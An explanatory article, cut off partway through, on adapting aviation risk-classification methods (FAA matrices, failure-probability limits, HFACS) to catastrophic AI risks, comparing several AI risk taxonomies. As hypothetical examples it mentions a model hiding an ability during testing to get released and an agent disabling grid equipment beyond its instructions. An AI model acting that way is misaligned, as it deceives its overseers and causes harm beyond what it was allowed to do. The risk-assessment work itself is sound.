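# Classifying catastrophic risks from advanced AI with methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries

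## What it means to classify a risk, and how aviation does it

Risk classification means sorting possible harms by cause, severity and likelihood, so that an organisation can decide which to deal with first and which activities to allow. Aviation and nuclear power have done this for a long time. A manufacturer seeking approval for a new airliner in the United States has to work out how the aircraft's systems could fail, classify each failure, and show that the worst ones are rare enough. Researchers and some developers have tried to apply such methods to catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as an attack with a pathogen that an AI system helped to design, or the loss of human control over a very capable system. They have less data than aircraft engineers, because airlines fly millions of hours every year and leave a long record of faults and accidents, while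 the worst AI events have never happened and there is little data on lesser ones.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, which people mix up in everyday speech. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a faulty valve, a flock of birds near a runway or a dangerous capability of an AI model. Harm is the damage itself, in deaths, injuries or losses. Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick's 1981 paper *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* defines risk through three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each set of answers describes one scenario, and the risk of an activity is the full list of scenarios with their likelihoods and damage.

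Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common shortcut of defining risk as likelihood multiplied by damage. A one-in-ten chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of 100,000 deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths, but hardly any regulator would treat them alike.

Suppose attackers use an AI model to help them break into the control systems of a power grid and cause a blackout. The hazard is the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in such systems. The harm is what results from the blackout, such as deaths in hospitals and unheated homes, lost output, and perhaps disorder. The risk is the whole scenario, with its likelihood over a stated period and the number of people it would hurt. The hazard can exist for years without harming anyone, and a developer can lower the risk without removing the hazard, for instance by controlling who may use the model.

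The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, describes a similar chain from cause to hazard to event to outcome in its handbook *Safety Risk Management Guidance* (2024). In one example, the cause is fatigue or distraction, and the hazard is the pilot losing track of the situation. An event occurs if the aircraft then departs from its expected operation. The outcome depends on the circumstances, since a lapse that is harmless in cruise may be fatal on landing. Engineers can therefore make the hazard rarer, stop it from turning into an accident, or make the accident less severe.

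Classification helps to find gaps. If the classes cover every possible outcome without overlapping, an empty class means either that nothing of that kind can occur or that nobody has thought of it yet. Classes also set priorities, which a safety office needs when it has forty open hazards and enough staff to handle ten. In aviation, though, their main use is to trigger action. The regulator decides in advance what each class requires, so engineers and managers do not have to argue, as a delivery date approaches, about how much protection a particular fault deserves.

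### Severity, likelihood and the matrix

The FAA sets out its general scheme in an internal order, *Safety Risk Management Policy* (Order 8040.4C, 2023). The order's common tables are meant for planned changes or newly found hazards that affect more than one FAA office. A team of specialists describes the system, lists the hazards, estimates the severity and likelihood of each possible effect, plots the results on a grid and proposes controls. Management, rather than the team, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

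Appendix C of the order contains five severity classes:

| Class | What places an effect in it |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Three or more deaths, or the loss of a crewed aircraft with at least one death |
| Hazardous | One or two deaths without the loss of a crewed aircraft; the loss of a crewed aircraft without deaths; or three or more serious injuries |
| Major | One or two serious injuries; three or more minor injuries; substantial damage to a crewed aircraft; or the loss of an uncrewed aircraft weighing at least 55 pounds |
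| Minor | One or two minor injuries; minor damage to a crewed aircraft; or substantial damage to an uncrewed aircraft weighing at least 55 pounds |
| Minimal | Negligible effect on safety |

The table's strength is that an accident investigator could count nearly everything in it, so two analysts who expect the same outcome should choose the same class. The classes cover only unintentional effects, which excludes deliberate attacks. The FAA guidance tells analysts to judge severity independently of likelihood, so an outcome doesn't get a milder class for being unlikely. It also tells them to assess each outcome of a hazard separately, because the same hazard may often cause a minor incident and, on rare occasions, a disaster.

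Likelihood is measured per flight hour and divided into seven bands. The five middle bands each span a factor of ten. To make such small probabilities easier to picture, the FAA order converts them into calendar time, assuming that aircraft exposed to the hazard fly 10 million hours a year.

| Band | Probability per flight hour | Frequency at 10 million hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| A, frequent | 1 in 100,000 or more | More than once every 4 days |
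| B, infrequent | From 1 in 1 million up to 1 in 100,000 | Between once every 4 days and once a month |
| C, extremely infrequent | From 1 in 10 million up to 1 in 1 million | Between once a month and once a year |
| D, remote | From 1 in 100 million up to 1 in 10 million | Once in 1 to 10 years |
| E, extremely remote | From 1 in 1 billion up to 1 in 100 million | Once in 10 to 100 years |
| F, improbable | From 1 in 10 billion up to 1 in 1 billion | Once in 100 to 1,000 years |
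| G, extremely improbable | Below 1 in 10 billion | Less than once in 1,000 years |

To find the band, an analyst divides the expected number of occurrences by the exposure, meaning the hours during which the hazard could cause harm. If an operation flies 100,000 hours a week, an effect that occurs once a week has a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. Some hazards depend on the number of flights rather than their length, such as landing gear collapsing after a hard landing. For these, the analyst should count flights and then convert the result to flight hours. United States airlines flew about 18 million hours in 9 million flights a year between 2009 and 2018, or two hours per flight, so an event that occurs once in a million flights occurs once in two million flight hours. AI has no unit as settled as the flight hour. Probabilities per year, per user and per query are different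 quantities, so the analyst has to choose one before assigning a band.

The quality of the evidence limits how low an estimate of likelihood may go. The FAA prefers analytical data, which follow from logic or calculation (the chance of two sixes with two dice is 1/36), then empirical data from observation (throwing the dice many times and counting), and last the judgement of experts. An analysis that rests largely on judgement may not place an effect in the lowest likelihood band, because experts cannot tell one in ten billion from one in a hundred billion. Where accidents are too few to count, analysts may use near misses, such as two aircraft that came too close, to estimate how often each class of outcome would follow.

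Severity and likelihood then meet on a risk matrix, a grid with severity along the horizontal axis and likelihood, on a logarithmic scale, up the vertical one. The FAA has one matrix for commercial aviation and another for general aviation (private and other small-scale flying), and it derived the boundaries between the coloured regions in both from accident data. Each region carries an instruction:

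- High risk (red) requires mitigation, tracking and monitoring, and only the highest level of management in the office concerned can accept it.
- Medium risk (yellow) is acceptable without further mitigation, but the office must keep tracking and monitoring it.
- Low risk (green) needs no active management, though the team must still document and report it.

A hazard takes the rating of its highest-risk effect, so a hazard with four possible effects is a high risk if one of them lies in the red region. Once the team has designed its controls, it plots the hazard again to see whether the residual risk, the part that remains with the controls in place, has fallen far enough. The FAA guidance warns against splitting one hazard into many narrow ones, which can replace one high risk with several low ones. For effects close to a boundary, analysts should consider adding the probabilities of all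 outcomes at least as severe. Risk matrices also have more general defects that such corrections do not remove.

New data may show that an aircraft type already in service carries more risk than the agency would have accepted at the outset, and the remedy may take months to build and install. The FAA order allows the higher risk to continue for a time while organisations develop the controls, and the office that certifies aircraft has separate limits for such periods.

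### From class of failure to permitted probability

The matrix helps officials rank many kinds of hazards. Airliner designers face a stricter version, in which a hazard's severity class sets the highest probability the regulator will allow. This rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which is binding and covers equipment and systems on large transport aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), known as Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, describes one acceptable way to comply. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) points out that the permitted risk also depends on the kind of flying, and that light sport and experimental aircraft face fewer and looser requirements than scheduled airliners.

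The circular classifies failure conditions. A failure condition, such as the loss of all braking, is an effect that one or more failures or errors have on the aircraft or the people in it. Engineers first ask what the effect would be, then how often it might occur.

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement |
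| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

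The notation 10⁻⁹ means one in a billion. Each step up in severity, from minor to catastrophic, divides the permitted probability by a hundred. Because failure-rate data are imprecise, the FAA interprets "about" in these limits to allow a calculated result of up to two times the limit for major conditions and three times for the two more severe classes.

The class also determines how much evidence the manufacturer must provide. For a minor condition, a review of the design and its installation is normally enough. A major condition on familiar equipment may need little more than that review and a satisfactory service record. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions require a detailed safety analysis, usually with both numbers and engineering argument, unless the installation is very simple and conventional or similar to one the agency has already approved. Nobody can test complex software exhaustively,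 so the class determines how rigorous its development process must be.

The two FAA schemes give the same words different cut-offs, so anyone who borrows from these tables needs to know which document a word comes from. "Remote" covers probabilities from about 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁷ in the circular, and from 10⁻⁷ down to 10⁻⁸ in the order. An accident that kills two people without loss of the aircraft is hazardous under the order but catastrophic under the circular, which defines "multiple fatalities" as two or more deaths. Both schemes set the threshold for a catastrophic accident far below what AI researchers mean by catastrophe.

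### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit for catastrophic failure conditions looks like the product of precise measurement. Its history, which the FAA circular tells in an appendix, is humbler. In the 1960s British regulators needed a safety standard for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
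2. About 10 per cent of them came from the design of aircraft systems, as opposed to causes such as weather or pilot error. Accidents of that origin should therefore stay below 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. An airliner has perhaps 100 different system failure conditions that would be catastrophic. If they share the allowance equally, each may use 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The third step was a matter of convenience. The Concorde standard at first limited only the total probability of all catastrophic failure conditions. To show that an aircraft met this limit, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the regulators found onerous and somewhat impractical. Giving each condition an equal share of the limit let engineers check one condition at a time. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has not changed the values since.

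All three inputs are approximate. The accident rate is given only to an order of magnitude, the 10 per cent is a rough estimate, and the hundred conditions are assumed, not counted. An aircraft with a thousand catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have a total rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, equal to the historical accident rate from all causes. Even a hundred conditions at the limit of one in a billion per hour would produce frequent accidents across a large fleet. At 18 million flight hours a year, one such condition on every United States airliner would occur about once in 56 years, and a hundred would together cause nearly two disasters a year.

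The FAA therefore says the values are not accident-rate goals or expectations. It keeps them because aircraft designed under them and the circular's other rules have proved acceptably safe in service. Decades of flying support the values better than their derivation does. Anyone proposing a similar limit for AI can copy the derivation, which needs only a tolerable total risk, a share of that risk and a count of failure types, but has no comparable service record to check the result against.

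### The single-failure rule

Much of the protection comes from fail-safe design, a principle that does not rely on probabilities. Engineers must assume that any single component or connection will fail during any one flight, even if it breaks only once in a trillion hours, and must show that the result would not be catastrophic. The figure of one in a billion applies only to combinations of failures. The Concorde regulators applied the principle so firmly that they at first set no numerical limit for individual catastrophic conditions.

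The FAA's definition of "single failure" includes any set of failures that engineers cannot show to be independent of one another. The failures of two pumps on the same power supply may count as one failure, and so may those of two sensors that the same mechanic can miscalibrate in the same way. This definition keeps engineers from understating the risk that both devices fail together. If two devices each fail once in 100,000 hours, multiplying their failure rates seems to give a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁰, but the multiplication is valid only if nothing can disable both at once. Engineers call something that can disable both a common cause, and the circular lists many possible ones, including leaking fluid, local fire, excessive voltage, manufacturing errors, and mistakes in the original requirements.

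As a narrow exception, an engineer may leave out a failure if any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude without hesitation that it would not happen. The engineer may not use probability calculations to argue this. That ban makes sense because a calculated probability of 10⁻¹² depends on the analyst having imagined every way the part could fail, and the ways the analyst missed are likely to matter more than the ones in the calculation. Separately, the FAA will consider a single failure that does harm only in combination with an extremely remote outside condition.

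For some hazards, the FAA does not use probabilities. It exempts certain failures of emergency lighting and evacuation equipment from the scheme because evacuations vary so much that it has not been able to define scenarios for the calculations. Instead, it prescribes design features or reliability demonstrations for that equipment. The FAA also considers it infeasible to quantify errors by crews and mechanics, so an applicant has to show that people can notice the problem and carry out the required action in time. The circular's definition of the external events that an analysis must consider excludes sabotage. Even the most quantified safety regime in common use therefore leaves human error and malice out of its calculations, and both are central to many AI scenarios.

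### How the class of one fault shapes a design

Suppose a valve sticks shut once in 100,000 flight hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. The regulatory requirements for the valve depend on what it feeds.

If a stuck valve would be a major failure condition, the design passes because the valve's failure rate meets the limit. Where similar valves have served well on other aircraft, a design review and that service record will usually satisfy the FAA. If the condition is hazardous, the same valve fails a hundred times more often than the limit allows. The manufacturer can look for a far more reliable valve or add a second one. A single valve is still allowed because the single-failure rule applies only to catastrophic conditions.

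Now let the valve feed something without which the aircraft cannot keep flying. The condition is catastrophic, and a single valve is out of the question at any level of reliability. The manufacturer adds a backup. This creates a new problem, for the backup sits idle and may break without anyone noticing. The FAA calls this a latent failure and expects the manufacturer to design it out if possible, for example with a monitor that alerts the crew. Only after showing that this is impractical may the manufacturer rely on periodic checks, and the limit then dictates how often they must take place:

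- The main valve fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the combined probability must not exceed 10⁻⁹. The chance that the backup is already broken must therefore stay at or below 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴.
- If the backup also fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, it reaches that chance after ten hours, since 10⁻⁵ × 10 = 10⁻⁴. Somebody, or an automatic test, has to check it every ten flight hours.
- With a main valve ten times as reliable, at 10⁻⁶ per hour, the backup may have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being broken, and the interval grows to 100 hours. It can hardly grow further, because 1 in 1,000 is also the FAA's normal ceiling for a hidden failure of this kind.

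All of this assumes that the valves fail independently. If contaminated fluid could jam both, the two jams count as one failure and the design is unacceptable, however low the product of the valves' failure rates. The engineers would have to separate the supply lines or use valves that work on different principles. A single judgement about severity has determined the number of valves, their layout, the monitoring and the maintenance schedule, so an error in that judgement would affect all of them.

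### Why AI researchers turned to these methods

By 2023 several companies had said they aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as or better than humans on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Hundreds of scientists and executives, some from those companies, had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yet the companies had no agreed way to assess such a risk. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) found that international frameworks for AI risk were too general for catastrophic cases, while more practical work mostly either invented new techniques or tried out one established technique at a time. They therefore reviewed the techniques that other industries already used. They acknowledged that risk managers in those industries would find many of the techniques obvious,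 but they chose to review them because they thought a company should know the standard methods before it devises its own.

They define catastrophic risk loosely, and very differently from the FAA, as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order worldwide. They began with IEC 31010, an international standard that catalogues risk assessment techniques, and added methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, which gave them more than 100 candidates. They then dropped techniques that deal only with risks to a business, neglect rare and extreme events, are meant to make people reliable at routine tasks, or were built mainly to measure the reliability of hardware. Among the rest, they favoured techniques that can handle complicated interactions, combine the views of different kinds of expert and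 be used to look ahead, because catastrophic AI risks "have never happened before and most likely will not happen twice". For the same reason they preferred qualitative techniques to quantitative ones, though they thought companies should at least try to quantify the risks.

Koessler and Schuett selected ten techniques. Three are for identifying risks: scenario analysis, the fishbone method (a diagram that traces a bad event back to its causes), and typologies and taxonomies. Five are for analysing risks: causal mapping, the Delphi technique for collecting expert forecasts, cross-impact analysis, bow tie analysis, and system-theoretic process analysis, which examines how the controls on a system can fail. The other two, checklists and risk matrices, are for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Koessler and Schuett most strongly recommended typologies and taxonomies, the Delphi technique,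 and risk matrices.

The selection leaves out much of what makes the aviation scheme exact. Aviation multiplies component failure rates together and compares the result with a limit, but the two authors judged hardware reliability much less important for AI catastrophes. They also doubted that the fault trees and event trees used in nuclear safety could give deep insight on their own, because such diagrams reduce interrelated technical, economic and political causes to chains of yes-or-no events. They mostly carried over the categories, structured expert opinion and a grid for setting priorities. They said these would not be sufficient to assess catastrophic risks from AI, and that companies should also test their models directly for dangerous capabilities and for the tendency to use them.

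## Sorting AI risks by cause and pathway

Severity classes group outcomes, but to prevent an outcome, an organisation also has to know its source. A company guards against a thief differently than against a careless engineer. Koessler and Schuett distinguish typologies, which are derived from concepts by deciding in advance which differences matter, from taxonomies, which are derived from observed cases. Since there have been no AI catastrophes to group, most schemes in this field start from concepts, even when they are called taxonomies.

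### How to build a set of categories

Aviation has a well-tried model in the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed in the late 1990s for the United States Navy and Marine Corps. Investigators had often blamed crashes on "pilot error", which gave the services little idea of what to change. HFACS builds on the psychologist James Reason's view that accidents happen when weaknesses at several levels of an organisation line up.

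| Level | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors of skill, decision or perception; routine and exceptional rule-breaking | A pilot descends below the permitted height without seeing the runway |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Fatigue, illness, poor crew coordination and similar conditions | The crew has been awake for 18 hours |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, badly planned operations, failure to correct a known problem, rule-breaking by supervisors | A manager rosters two inexperienced pilots together |
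| Organisational influences | Management of resources, working climate, procedures | The airline has cut its training budget |

All four examples could come from one crash. Investigators using HFACS classify each cause of an accident separately, so one crash can receive codes at every level even though each cause belongs in only one category. Most AI schemes classify whole scenarios instead, which explains much of the disagreement between them.

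To build such a scheme, researchers first collect known risks from incident records, publications and brainstorming. Koessler and Schuett mention a typical starting point, a long, unstructured list of sources of existential risk from AI that Kokotajlo and Wei drew up in 2019. Researchers then choose a principle for dividing the risks and group them by it. Finally, they look for empty cells, try to fill them, and check whether new cases fit.

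Suppose a developer has listed three risks: fraudsters clone voices, a user follows bad medical advice, and an AI agent deletes a customer's database by mistake. The developer sorts them by who acts (a person or the AI), whether the actor intended the result, and whether the action happens before or after release. This gives eight cells. All three risks fall after release, so the four cells before release are empty, which prompts the developer to ask what could go in them. One possibility is an employee who plants a backdoor in the training data. Another is a model that conceals an ability during testing so that the developer will release it. The developer can add both to the list, though sorting risks this way doesn't show how likely they are.

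The finished categories should not overlap, because otherwise two analysts may file the same item under different headings, making any count unreliable. To check for overlap, several people can sort the same items independently and compare the results, as the developers of HFACS did. The categories should also leave no gaps. A builder can guarantee this by dividing everything with yes-or-no questions, or more easily by adding a category called "other", so the absence of gaps proves little. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) illustrate this with a scheme that sorts risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which has no gaps or overlap but is useless. They also want a scheme to reveal new risks or suggest helpful interventions.

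### Accident, misuse and structure

For years, people usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, and accidents as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. People worried about misuse try to keep powerful systems away from bad actors, while those worried about accidents work on making systems more robust and easier to understand.

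Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that this division limited attention to the last step before the harm. Technology can also create danger by changing the incentives of people who neither misuse it nor suffer a malfunction. If AI helped one nuclear power track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, and a war could follow without any AI system taking part. They call this view structural. To apply it, they imagine one person or company behaving better. If the risk would hardly change, the cause lies in the situation, much as the steepness of a slope explains an avalanche better than the event that set it off.

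The main example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. An investigator using HFACS could record both the disabled brake and the pressure from above, while an analyst who had to classify the whole crash as either an accident or a structural failure would have to leave one of them out.

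Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to complement misuse and accident, but later writers often made it a third category. Koessler and Schuett, for example, divide AI catastrophes into misuse, accident and structural risks. The three labels help check that a list of risks is balanced, but they overlap, since competition between companies can contribute to both a malfunction and a theft.

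### Accountability and stage of development

Critch and Russell sort by accountability instead: whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. They borrow their method from fault trees, diagrams in which safety engineers start from an unwanted event and branch through the conditions that could produce it. Because the branches at each point cover every possibility, the end points do too. The result is six types:

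- **Diffusion of responsibility:** no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology that does the harm.
- **Bigger than expected:** the creators did not expect the technology to affect society on a large scale.
- **Worse than expected:** the creators expected a large effect and thought it would be good.
- **Wilful indifference:** the creators accept harm as a side effect of something else they want, such as profit.
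- **Criminal weaponisation:** criminals create or turn AI technology to do harm.
- **State weaponisation:** a state does so, for instance in war.

The five types after the first depend on what the technology's creators intended. Critch and Russell added the first type, diffusion of responsibility, to cover cases where there may be no single creator with a single intention. They criticise an earlier scheme by Roman Yampolskiy for assuming that there always is one. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped about a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes, though no single company caused it. Critch and Russell also tell a fictional story in which competing firms automate their management until a web of companies trades largely with itself. Each step benefits its users, but the web eventually uses up resources that people need to live.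 An analyst looking for a malicious actor or a faulty product would probably miss this scenario.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort catastrophes mainly by the AI's stage of development: before it starts to improve itself, during its rapid rise, and after it has taken over the world. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, summarises their second axis as whose agency is at work: a human's, the AI's, a human's and an AI's together, many agents', or nobody's. The scheme produced several dozen scenarios, including some that Turchin and Denkenberger had not found in earlier lists, which is what a search for empty cells should achieve. They concluded that safety measures must differ by stage. The boundaries between stages are harder to apply, because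 AI systems already do part of the research that goes into their successors and an analyst would struggle to say when self-improvement begins.

### A taxonomy of taxonomies

So many schemes for classifying AI risks now exist that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere have studied the schemes themselves. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents. These documents often used the same word for different things. "Privacy", for example, could mean a model leaking its training data or a citizen's freedom from government surveillance.

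Their method is a practical version of the steps above. They picked an existing scheme that seemed suitable, tried to place every risk in it, changed the categories where a risk didn't fit, and repeated this until every risk fit. A single scheme did not work, so the team built two. As Slattery, Saeri and colleagues explained in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), an earlier version of the work, some documents classify broad causes, such as "diffusion of responsibility", while others list particular hazards, such as noisy training data, and the two kinds of category do not map onto each other.

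The Causal Taxonomy records who caused a risk (human, AI or other), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Each risk gets exactly one value for each of these three factors. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation or malicious use, and 24 subdomains. A risk may belong to several of these.

Of the coded risks, 62 per cent arise after deployment and 13 per cent before it. The average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and only 7 per cent of documents deal with risks from several AI systems interacting. These figures measure how often writers mention risks, not how likely or severe those risks are, which Slattery and colleagues did not try to record. A developer can still use them to find areas that its own list of risks covers poorly.

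The causing entity is "other" in 21 per cent of cases, because the source named no cause or described an interaction between people and AI. The scheme leaves few gaps partly because this large category takes in whatever does not fit elsewhere. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks in the same way, a test that HFACS has undergone.

### Dimensions and system aspects

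Another way to handle overlapping categories is to drop them and describe each risk by several properties. Chin does this for six catastrophic risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and sudden and gradual loss of control over AI. Chin rates cyberattacks, which the paper calls cyber offence, as follows.

| Dimension | Options | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|
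| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Intentional |
| Competency | The AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Competent |
| Entity | Humans, AI or a combination | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent, or several interacting | Single agent |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades | Linear |
| Reach | Harm falls mainly on those involved, or spills over to others | Internalised |
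| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect | First-order |

Chin attaches countermeasures to the options, such as checks on customers' identity for an intentional risk and impact assessments and similar tools for a spillover. A wrong rating can therefore leave out a safeguard. The rating "internalised" fits an attack on a power grid badly, because nearly everyone who loses electricity is a bystander. "Linear" is also doubtful, since a grid is a coupled system in which one failure can cause others. Chin's own list of consequences for cyber offence includes broken supply chains and international conflict, which also harm people who were not involved. For gradual loss of control, Chin rates competency as "variable" in the discussion but "competent" in the summary table. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective, and a second rater would be an easy safeguard to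 add.

Chin then maps a pathway for each risk, from hazard through event to consequence. For cyber offence, a developer releases a capable model, a malicious actor uses it in an attack, and the attack damages critical infrastructure. The pathway shows where to intervene, whether by changing the model's abilities, strengthening the defences of possible targets, or preparing to limit the damage afterwards. As a precedent, Chin cites Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly disabled 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Stuxnet was discovered in 2010 and probably did not involve modern AI, so it shows only that code can break industrial equipment.

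Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the parts of the AI system and its surroundings. Their framework, PRA for AI, adapts a method that the nuclear and aerospace industries use to estimate the chances of rare accidents. It uses four groups of aspects to find hazards: what the system can do, what it knows, what its environment enables it to do (its "affordances"), and what it would affect. For an attack on a power grid, these might be long-term planning, knowledge of industrial control systems, the ability to run code on the internet, and the electricity supply. Each group is divided through five levels in all, down to individual hazards. The hazards listed are only examples, and assessors must add those that matter for their own system.

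Wisakanto and colleagues suggest raising one aspect at a time to its highest plausible level, holding the others fixed, and asking what new harm becomes possible. For example, an assessor might leave an agent's access to tools unchanged and imagine that it knew control systems as well as the best specialist. They also separate hazards of competence, where the AI succeeds at something nobody should want, from hazards of incompetence, where it fails at a useful task. They expect competence to cause the larger harms, but ordinary tests of accuracy and reliability mostly catch incompetence.

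The categories overlap on purpose, because real risks cross boundaries and a strict division might hide the connections between them. This is sensible for finding hazards, since reviewing the same hazard twice takes an assessor only a few extra minutes. Overlap becomes a problem when someone adds up likelihoods across categories and counts one attack two or three times.

### One attack under three schemes

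A detailed hypothetical version of the power-grid attack makes the differences easier to see. At some point in a given year, a criminal group uses an AI agent to break into the control systems of a region's power grid and cuts off the electricity for two weeks. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. This agent is a general-purpose product, and its developer sells it for other work and prohibits such attacks.

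An event fits this scenario only if the attackers are criminals, not a state, and the agent does a substantial part of the break-in. An attack in which the agent only proofread an email does not qualify. An hour-long outage is a lesser event, and an intrusion that the utility stops in time is a near miss. The scenario does not specify whether the developer knew what the agent could do, whether the utility had ignored warnings, or whether the group wanted the outage to last so long. These details can change how the event is classified.

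| Scheme | Class of the attack | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, perhaps with structural causes | The agent does much more damage than the group wanted |
| Critch and Russell | Criminal weaponisation, if the group's purpose decides; otherwise worse than expected or wilful indifference | Whose intentions count, and what the developer knew |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human, intentional, after deployment; subdomain "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" | Whether the group or the agent chose the decisive steps |

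Under both schemes, somebody meant harm, but the schemes differ on who the responsible actor is. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme, the user's purpose is enough to class the attack as misuse. Critch and Russell define most of their types by the intentions of the technology's creators, and the company that built this agent wanted to sell a useful product. If the analyst treats the group as the creator because it turned the agent into a weapon, the attack belongs under criminal weaponisation. If the analyst treats the company as the creator, the blackout counts as the result of a product that turned out worse than expected, or of one that the company released with indifference to the danger.

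The choice of actor also affects how a scenario is classified under the Causal Taxonomy. Suppose the group wanted a one-hour outage to back up a ransom demand, and the agent, told only to "keep the pressure on", disabled equipment that took two weeks to replace. The group caused and intended an attack, but the two-week outage came from the agent's choices and nobody intended it. An analyst could code the scenario as human and intentional, as AI and unintentional, or as "other". Classifying each cause separately, as in HFACS, removes the difficulty, because the group's decision to attack and the agent's decision to disable the equipment become separate entries.

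The attack also fits the Domain Taxonomy's subdomain for AI with dangerous capabilities, whose description explicitly includes mass harm by malicious people. Both classifications are correct under the taxonomy's rules, but they would lead to different offices handling the attack, since a police unit deals with criminals and a testing team deals with capabilities.

### Where negligence belongs

The developer's possible indifference relates to an old complaint about dividing risks into accidents and misuse. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that most existential risk from AI ("x-risk") lies between the two. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulators stop them, because they gain from the product while others bear much of the danger. Calling the result an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses the companies,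 while calling it misuse suggests that they intended destruction, which hardly anyone wants.

Several readers defended the word "accident" in the discussion under Krueger's post. Rohin Shah said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular is at fault. Erich Grunewald noted that aviation uses "accident" for an unplanned and undesired loss, no matter how seriously engineers had taken the risk. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some word that distinguishes an AI doing what its makers intended from one doing what they never wanted. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident, but objected mainly to using the two terms as a dichotomy.

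Krueger is right that a choice between only accident and misuse can leave out the developers' conduct, which a regulator could influence. Suppose the criminals in the grid scenario could get their agent from either of two developers. One tested its agent carefully but missed its skill with control systems. The other found the skill in testing but released the agent without further safeguards because a competitor was about to launch. The criminals do the same thing in both cases, so an analyst limited to those two categories will classify both as misuse and won't record the difference between the developers.

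The problem is that there are too few options, more than how they are worded. Critch and Russell's category of wilful indifference would fit the second developer. HFACS has a category for the same conduct by aircraft operators, failure to correct a known problem. The Causal Taxonomy does less well because it defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which puts harm that a developer foresaw and accepted in the same class as the criminals' plan. An organisation can keep "accident" in its neutral engineering sense if it separately records what each party knew and which precautions it omitted.

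No single scheme handles the actor, the subject and the conduct equally well, so there is good reason to keep at least two that sort by different things. A list of accidents and misuses adds little to a scheme that already has a column for intent, but a scheme by cause and a scheme by subject complement each other, as the MIT team found when it could not merge them. Adding more schemes brings diminishing returns. The Causal Taxonomy allows 27 combinations of entity, intent and timing, and crossing them with 24 subdomains gives 648 cells, too many for a safety team to examine. A workable arrangement is to use one scheme without overlapping categories for counting and the other as a checklist for what the first has missed.

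### Two trials of safety-engineering methods

Categories show which kinds of risk to look for. Engineers use step-by-step methods to find particular routes to harm inside a system, and two groups of researchers have tried such methods on AI.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, chose two methods. One is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team divides a system into functions or process steps and identifies how each could go wrong. For each failure mode, the team identifies the effect, the cause and the means of detection, then scores the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the difficulty of detection from 1 to 10. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, which it uses to decide what to fix first.

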